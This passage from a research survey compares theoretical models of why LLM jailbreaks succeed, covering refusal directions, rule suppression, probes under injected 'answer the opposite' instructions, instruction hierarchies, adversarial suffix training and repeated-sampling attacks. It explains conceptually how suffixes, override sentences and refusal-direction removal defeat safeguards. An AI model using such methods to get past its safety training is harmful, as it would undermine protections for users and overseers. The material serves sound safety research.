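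Adding or removing the refusal direction turns refusal on or off without changing a rule. The Horn-rule reasoner would behave the same way, because "reject" would be one place in its proof state, and anyone who could edit that place could switch the rejection on or off. The refusal direction is compatible with a proof state that stores each conclusion separately, but it doesn't show that the model reached the conclusion by applying a rule.

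Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies sets of up to five independent directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, any positive combination of which also controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a different direction for each, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But adding any of these directions has much the same effect on how often the model refuses. A proof state with a single place for "reject" is therefore too simple a model of refusal, though the directions seem to share a component.

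Models also represent harm separately from refusal. *Minionese* describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. After a successful jailbreak, a model may still represent the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, where the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.16.

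This matches rule suppression in the logic model, where the condition is true but the conclusion is missing. These results would count against attention slipping if it meant that the model no longer recognised the request as harmful. The findings fit together better if the model recognises the harm at the position of the request, but too little of that information reaches the end of the input, where the model decides whether to refuse. This explanation remains a conjecture because no experiment here follows both signals and the attention between them through the same attacks.

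### True facts behind false answers

Xue and colleagues reported that probes on GPT-2 tended to find the attacker's state instead of the correct one when a suffix was present. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) seem to have found the opposite for Tulu-2-13B, a chat model based on Llama 2. Their probes recovered true statements from the model's vectors even when the model answered incorrectly.

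Each text in their experiment described two people by country, occupation and favourite food, which makes six statements. The probes first identified names and attributes at individual tokens, then matched each attribute with a person. For the attack, the researchers began the text with a sentence telling the model to always answer the opposite. The table shows how often all six statements were right, first in the model's answers and then in the probes' output.

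| Text | Asking: clean | Asking: attacked | Probes: clean | Probes: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 7% | 97% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 4% | 55% | 55% |
| Spanish translations | 40% | 6% | 26% | 24% |

The attack made almost no difference to the probes' results. Even without an attack, the probes made errors on the longer texts, but usually on only some of the six statements. On the stories, the overlap between the probes' statements and the true ones averaged 0.90 with or without the attack.

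The probes did less well in the other two tests. In one, Feng and colleagues trained the model to give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. After this training, the model never gave a correct set of statements when asked, while the probes' score fell from 26% to 9% and their overlap from 0.78 to 0.68. In the other, a test of gender stereotypes, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased. So the claim that the model's internal facts stay accurate holds for the simple injection but only partly for the other tests.

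The injection is also an easy case, because a model told to give the opposite answer needs the right answer to follow the instruction. A model that overlooks a fact because of a jailbreak suffix wouldn't need to keep that fact anywhere.

The results from GPT-2 and Tulu don't contradict each other, because the probes were applied at different positions. Xue and colleagues used the last token, while Feng and colleagues used the tokens that state the facts. Under fact amnesia, the hand-set network keeps the original facts row in its table, because the attacker can't alter existing rows. A probe on that row would still find the sheep after it had disappeared from the new proof state. In a language model, the attention mask likewise keeps a suffix from altering the vectors of earlier tokens. Feng and colleagues' attack came before the facts, so it could have changed the facts' vectors, but it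 mostly didn't.

A stronger challenge to the logic model concerns its assumption that the bottom row holds one complete proof state. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) gives Llama-3.1-70B descriptions of objects in boxes and operations that change the boxes' contents. Probes couldn't consistently read the contents of all the boxes from the final token. Xue and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 models may have gathered the whole state at the final token because the single task they were trained on required it. If large general-purpose models leave their facts spread over many positions, an attack can keep the model from using those facts without having to overwrite them.

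### Long inputs and long reasoning

In the hand-set network, additional rows weaken every rule by taking some of its attention. Tests of language models don't show a similarly steady decline in refusals as inputs get longer. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests models that use tools and finds that their refusal rates change unpredictably with input length. The rates rose significantly for some models, although the researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused these refusals. General performance declined more consistently and had fallen sharply by the time inputs reached about 100,000 tokens, even in models that accept more than a million. A model that performs worse may also be less able to carry out a harmful task, so counting refusals doesn't show whether a long input has made it more dangerous.

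A model's written reasoning also lengthens its context. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) finds that as the reasoning gets longer, attention to a harmful request falls relative to attention to the harmless part of the prompt. Simple dilution can't explain this, because both parts of the prompt stay the same and dilution would reduce attention to both in the same proportion.

Written reasoning can also determine whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four open models that write out their reasoning before answering. When they fixed the reasoning text, the decision to refuse or comply varied much less. In models trained on another model's reasoning, a small difference in the first sentence of the reasoning could completely determine that decision. Removing the refusal direction still made these models more compliant,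 but less reliably than in models without written reasoning, and it damaged their other abilities.

The theoretical reasoner also depends on its earlier output, because each new proof state becomes part of its input. This makes the evidence from ordinary chat models harder to apply. Ben-Tov and colleagues found the decisive step at the last few tokens before the answer, but a reasoning model may generate hundreds more tokens before it complies or refuses, and each of them can attend to the rule, the request and the suffix again.

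The format of the reasoning can affect refusals. When some models skip their reasoning, an empty pair of tags takes its place. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that focus on this empty span when the request is harmful. Disabling them reduced refusals significantly more than disabling random heads. These heads seem to support refusal by attending to the empty span rather than to a rule or the request, and the logic model has no equivalent mechanism.

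The evidence on attention is also limited to fairly small models. Ben-Tov and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Hung and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion weights. Results for models with about 70 billion weights concern the contributions of individual heads, the refusal direction and the tracking of objects in boxes. None of these studies blocks attention from an adversarial suffix in a model of that size. Only the companies that own closed models such as Claude or GPT-6 can do the experiment on them.

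## What the logic model leaves out, and other small models that include it

The logic model covers only rules written in the prompt. A refusal learned in training has no row in the model's input table for an attacker to suppress or a developer to boost.

Suppose a rule is moved into the hand-set network's weights, so that the feedforward step reads the place for "bomb" after attention has updated it and switches on "reject" if the value is high enough. An attacking row that subtracts from "reject" would then act too early, because the feedforward step adds the refusal afterwards. Fact amnesia, however, would become more powerful. It acts too late to stop a rule in the prompt from using a starting fact, but here it would erase "bomb" just before the feedforward step reads it, so the refusal would never happen. This would fit the finding that harmful requests lose attention during successful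 jailbreaks.

### Exceptions

Suppose a policy is to reject questions about bombs unless the user is an administrator. The earlier guardrail made "the user is not an administrator" a condition, so it applies only if someone lists that statement among the facts. The policy needs a default that assumes users are not administrators until there is evidence that they are.

*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of reasoning, calls it non-monotonic because new evidence can require a model to withdraw a conclusion. Horn logic doesn't allow this. A model that withdraws its rejection when given the fact that the user is an administrator follows the policy, but by Xue and colleagues' definitions it violates monotonicity.

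The hand-set network can represent some exceptions, but only with a negative entry. The row (administrator, −reject) cancels the guardrail "bomb→reject" whenever the user is an administrator. It works the same way as the row Xue and colleagues use for rule suppression. The numbers alone therefore don't show whether a row is a legitimate exception or an attack, because that depends on who wrote it, which the table doesn't record.

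The exception also has to apply in time. If the network must first derive "administrator" from a password, the guardrail applies in round 1 and the exception only in round 2. Five rows apply in round 2, and with μ = 5 each has a factor of 1. The place for "reject" gets 1 from the old state, 1 from the guardrail, 1 from the record of round 1 and −1 from the exception. The total is 2, so the rejection stays.

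Logicians have long studied rules that override one another. In a standard example, which *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) develops further, one shouldn't eat with one's fingers, but one should when the dish is asparagus. The more specific rule overrides the general one, while an unrelated duty, such as using a napkin, still holds. A good exception therefore removes one conclusion and keeps the rest, which is also how Xue and colleagues describe a successful suppression attack.

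### Priorities and instruction hierarchies

Instructions from different people can also conflict. If the system prompt requires answers in English and the user asks for French, Horn logic derives both "answer in English" and "answer in French" without producing a contradiction. An added rule could derive "contradiction" from the two, but it wouldn't determine which instruction to follow.

An instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by their source. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) traces the idea for language models to Wallace and colleagues (2024). The system prompt usually ranks first, then the user, then the output of tools such as a web search. A jailbreak counts as a hierarchy failure if it makes the model act against a higher-ranked instruction.

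*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) formally defines the active instructions as all the instructions in the input except those that conflict with one of higher rank. A model has to identify the instructions, work out which are active, and write an answer that obeys the active ones. Adding an instruction to the system prompt can therefore remove a user's instruction from the active set, whereas adding a Horn rule in the logic model never disables another rule. By the logic model's definition, a model that correctly ignores the request for French violates maximality because it has skipped an applicable rule.

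The hierarchy distinguishes cases that the logic model treats the same. Xue and colleagues got Llama 2 to break its rules with a sentence telling it to forget its earlier instructions. Because the sentence came from the user, it should not have overridden the system prompt. If the developer had put the same sentence at the end of the system prompt, Llama 2 would have been right to obey it.

Even a fixed ranking is too simple for some policies. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) distinguishes default theories with fixed priorities from those with variable priorities, where reasons in the situation determine which rules outrank others. A system prompt that lets users choose the language of the answer needs variable priorities, because the user's instructions outrank the developer's only on that point.

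Language models don't all follow the hierarchy. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions about format, wording or style, where a program can check compliance. Some models favoured the system prompt, some the user, and in others it made no difference where an instruction appeared. Llama-3.1-8B usually obeyed the user, but a weighted sum of the entries in its internal vectors predicted which instruction it would follow. Shifting the vectors in a suitable direction raised obedience to the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%. The paper tested this intervention on one model and four conflicts, none about safety.

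Other researchers train the model to follow the ranking. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), the system prompt asks the model to process the user's message in one way, and the user asks it to process the system prompt in another. Neither request is harmful, so the model has to choose between them by rank. After training, the models did about as well as the originals on eight benchmarks without conflicting instructions. A constant attention boost, by contrast, weakens harmless user instructions even when there is no conflict.

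*Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of such conflicts by testing each model with and without the lower-ranked instruction. The difference shows how much the conflict lowers performance, apart from the difficulty of the task.

### Rules with "for all" and "there exists"

Propositional logic has no variables, so a rule such as "Never show a customer another customer's address" must be written separately for every ordered pair of customers, which makes 999,000 rules for 1,000 customers. Each rule also needs its own statement, such as "customer 12 asks for customer 40's address", so each row in the hand-set network would have about two million entries. The number of statements is fixed in advance, so adding a customer would require a new network.

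"There exists" causes no problem in a rule's condition. For example, "if any attachment is infected, don't forward the email" becomes one Horn rule per attachment. But a rule with "there exists" in its conclusion can keep forward chaining from ever stopping. Suppose every account must have a guarantor, and every guarantor must have an account. If each guarantor is a new person, every round adds one more person and one more account. Xue and colleagues mention this risk of infinitely many new facts as a reason why their method doesn't easily extend to such rules.

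Existing rule languages can express much of what the logic model leaves out. *Multi-paradigm Logic Programming in the ErgoAI System* (2026) describes one that has both variables and rules that other rules can override. Xue and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer of a specific size can apply Horn rules. Nobody has yet proved the same for a language like ErgoAI's, so it remains open which attacks would follow.

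### Recognising the request

The logic model also starts from facts that are already correct. If the user asks about bombs, the table contains "bomb", however the user phrased the question. In practice, a model can fail to recognise a request. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that restating harmful requests in logical notation usually led to more unsafe answers, although the effect varied greatly between models. A theory of these failures has to include how a model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

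### A grammar model of safety training

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built a small model of that learning process in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They start by observing that a single word rarely makes a request harmful. "Design a bomb" is harmful, but "design a cycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. In Horn logic, the rule "design∧bomb→refuse" would state both conditions, but their network has to learn from examples which combinations are unsafe.

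Each artificial request consists of task tokens and text tokens. A task token stands for an operation that replaces every symbol with another, as in a simple cipher. The text comes from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds strings by expanding symbols at random. Some branches of the grammar are mostly safe and others mostly unsafe, but whether a request is safe also depends on the task. Jain and colleagues first trained small transformers to carry out all the tasks. They then applied three methods of safety training, which taught the networks to output a refusal symbol for unsafe combinations of task and text.

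Safety training left most of the network's behaviour unchanged. In the later layers, the internal vectors for safe and unsafe requests separated into two clusters. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues subtracted the old feedforward weights from the new ones. The difference had a strong effect on unsafe requests and almost none on safe ones. When they increased this difference beyond what training had produced, the network trained with the weakest method resisted jailbreaks better and still handled safe requests well. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the weights and saw the behaviour change.

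They then attacked the networks in several ways. Some attacks combined a safe task with an unsafe one. Another replaced a familiar task token with one that had the same function but never appeared in safety training, like a request in an unusual language. In successful attacks, the internal vectors looked like those of safe requests, and the weight change from safety training hardly affected these vectors. The attacks therefore didn't trigger the refusal mechanism, though it was still there.

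One of the measurements by Jain and colleagues has a problem similar to that of the attention figures for GPT-2. To compare clusters, they average the vectors over a stretch of tokens that can include the answer, and a network that has started to comply will resemble one that is answering a safe request. But they measured the effect of the weight change at the last token of the request, before any answer existed, so compliance can't explain that result.

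Stronger training methods separated the clusters further and generally made attacks harder. Even so, attack success rates against one of these methods ranged from 31.5% for mixed tasks to 97.2% for text drawn from both safe and unsafe branches.

To test language models, Jain and colleagues wrote 500 safe and unsafe instructions with a similar structure. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B separated these into clusters more clearly than the versions without chat training. Chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so safety training may not explain the whole difference. The comparison is cleaner in the artificial setting, because the networks could already follow instructions before safety training.

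### A regression model of adversarial training

Developers can also train a model on jailbreaks directly. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for prompts that jailbreak the current model, and the model learns to refuse them. Searching for long suffixes takes a lot of compute, so Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) asked in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* whether training on short ones is enough.

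Their small model does arithmetic instead of logic. The input contains N examples, each a list of d numbers x with an answer y, and the network must predict the answer for a new x. Within one input, each y is a weighted sum of the entries of its x, and the weights are the same for every example. The weights differ between inputs, so the network must infer them from the examples. The attacker appends M more examples and may shift each x by a distance of up to ε. The network has one layer of linear attention, which uses the raw attention scores without softmax.

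Fu and colleagues prove what adversarial training produces in this network, using a simplified loss that is never smaller than the real one. In the simplest case, where the entries of x are independent with variance 1, the trained network multiplies its estimate by

c = 1 / (1 + (d + 1)/(N + M) + ε²·d·M²/(N + M)²)

Training on longer suffixes makes c smaller, so the network responds less to every example, hostile or not. For suffixes that are long enough to matter but still short compared with N, c shrinks roughly as 1/M². The squared error that an attack can cause grows with the square of its own suffix length and with c², so it is proportional to

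M_test² / M_train⁴

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term constant. Fu and colleagues conclude that resisting suffixes of length M requires training only on lengths on the order of √M.

The formula also shows that this protection makes the network less accurate when nobody attacks it. With N = 100, d = 10 and ε² = 10, c is 0.90 without adversarial training, 0.52 after training on 10 hostile examples and 0.08 after training on 50. In the last case, the network outputs less than a tenth of the correct value. The theorem doesn't exclude this outcome, because its upper bound on the error is always at least four times the error of a network that answers 0 to everything. The theorem describes how the error grows, but doesn't show that the trained network is useful.

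Language models fared better. Fu and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion weights on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with suffixes of up to 120. Training on 20-token suffixes was enough to lower the attacks' success rate by at least 30% in every experiment. The models' ordinary answers got somewhat worse, but the models remained usable.

For GCG attacks, success rates correlated with √M_test/M_train in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This is stronger evidence that success rises with the attacker's length and falls with the training length than that it follows a square root, since any formula with those two trends would also correlate. For attacks not used in training, the correlation appeared only in some models. In Llama 3 8B it was 0.26 for one such attack and 0.0 for another. Two other attacks almost never succeeded after training, so there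 was little variation in their success rates to correlate.

Suffix length mattered least for PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites a request in ordinary prose until another complies. Its success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 84% to 53% after training on 5-token suffixes, and to 55% after training on 50-token suffixes. Fu and colleagues suggest that attacks with and without suffixes may work through different mechanisms.

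Their training changed only the query and key matrices, which determine the attention weights, so any protection the models gained must have come from a change in where they attend. Jain and colleagues instead found the effect of safety training in the feedforward weights, but they looked mainly at those weights and trained on different data. A model may well be able to learn to refuse through either its attention or its feedforward weights.

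### Language models as mixtures of behaviours

The theory in Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, has no layers or attention at all. They treat a language model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved and one badly behaved. Before any prompt, the bad source has a small weight w. Each sentence of the prompt then shifts the weights according to Bayes' rule:

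odds of the bad source = w/(1 − w) · P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

P₋ and P₊ are the probabilities that the bad and the good source would produce the prompt. If the attacker writes sentences typical of the bad source, each one raises the log odds by at least some amount g on average. The bad source therefore starts to dominate after about ln(1/w)/g sentences.

Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

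(ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/g

sentences is long enough to bring the model's average behaviour within ε of the bad source's, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their experiments with Llama models suggest values of 18 to 30 for ln(1/w) and 5 to 20 for g. With ln(1/w) = 20, g = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Safety training that made the bad source a thousand times less likely would add only 1.4 sentences. The guarantee disappears only if w is exactly zero.

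In this theory, a system prompt is earlier text that favours the good source, with no special rank. An attacker can outweigh it with a proportionally longer prompt. A refusal during a conversation also favours the good source, because it adds well-behaved text to the context.

To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to express disagreeable attitudes and used its sentences as prompts for the ordinary chat version. From their measurements, they estimated that the switch should happen after about three sentences, and the chat model's behaviour turned negative at about that point. A system prompt delayed this by roughly one sentence. But the disagreeable copy is only a stand-in for the bad source, and a model that just imitates the style of its context would behave much the same. The experiment also doesn't cover suffixes that look like gibberish, which a badly behaved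 writer would be unlikely to write.

More surprisingly, g was about five times smaller in the version of Llama without chat training. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, which would help an attacker evoke it. If training doubled ln(1/w) but made g five times as large, the required prompt would be 60% shorter.

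### Repeated attempts

The small reasoners always give the same output for the same input, so repeating a failed attack achieves nothing. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so an attack that fails once may succeed when repeated. Two theories from 2026 use ideas from the physics of disordered materials to predict how quickly repeated attempts succeed.

*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) describes possible answers as points in a landscape of valleys, some of which are unsafe. A jailbreak prompt tilts the landscape towards the unsafe valleys. If p is the chance that one answer to a request is safe, the share of requests with only safe answers after k attempts is the average of p^k. This share falls slowly, as a power of k, when some requests have a p very close to 1. If a strong attack lowers every p below a limit such as 0.99,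 the share falls exponentially, and fewer than 1% of requests still have only safe answers after 500 attempts.

Llama-3.2-3B showed the fast decline under attack, while a stronger OpenAI model showed the slow one. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes both laws. He models each request as having a barrier whose height changes when the attacker randomly alters the input. In his theory, the decline doesn't follow a fixed power, and the exponential phase may be due to the test sets. Any finite list of requests has a hardest one, and once only the hardest few are left, the decline looks exponential whatever law holds for requests in general. He fitted the theory to at most 100 altered versions of each request, and it predicted the results for 10,000 versions in open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The theory doesn't cover attacks such as GCG, which improve a suffix step by step.

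### Where the predictions differ

The logic, grammar, regression and mixture models describe different parts of a jailbreak, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against another. For example, the fall in attention on suppressed rules fits the logic model, but the grammar and mixture models make no predictions about attention.

Two of these theories predict different effects from harmless filler text. Enough filler stops the hand-set network from deriving anything new, but in the mixture model, filler that both sources are equally likely to write leaves the odds unchanged. Neither theory predicts the erratic refusal rates that language models show on long inputs.

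The two models could also be compared by examining the internal vector at the last token before the answer. If the logic model is right, the vector after rule suppression should still contain "bomb" and lack only "reject". If the grammar model is right, the whole vector should resemble that of a safe request. Signs of harm at earlier tokens would be compatible with both models. The experiment would need both a rule in the prompt and a trained refusal, because the logic model describes only prompt rules and the grammar model only trained refusals.

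The table sets out what each theory implies for a successful attack.

| Observation | Logic model | Grammar model | Regression model | Mixture model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | falls on the rule if the attack draws attention away; changes little if it cancels the rule | no prediction | a high-scoring row takes no weight from the others, as there is no softmax | no prediction |
| Internal representations | under rule suppression, the conditions are present but the conclusion is missing | resemble those of a safe request | the estimate inferred from the examples shifts | approach those of a badly behaved writer |
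| Longer suffixes | more hostile rows strengthen the attack; harmless rows that apply weaken all rules | more optimised vectors strengthen the attack | the bound on squared error grows with the square of the length | the odds of bad behaviour grow exponentially if the text is typical of it; neutral text has no effect |
| Further safety training | no prediction, as the rules are in the prompt | clusters move apart and attacks become harder | doubling the training length offsets a fourfold longer attack | bad behaviour becomes rarer but may become easier to evoke |
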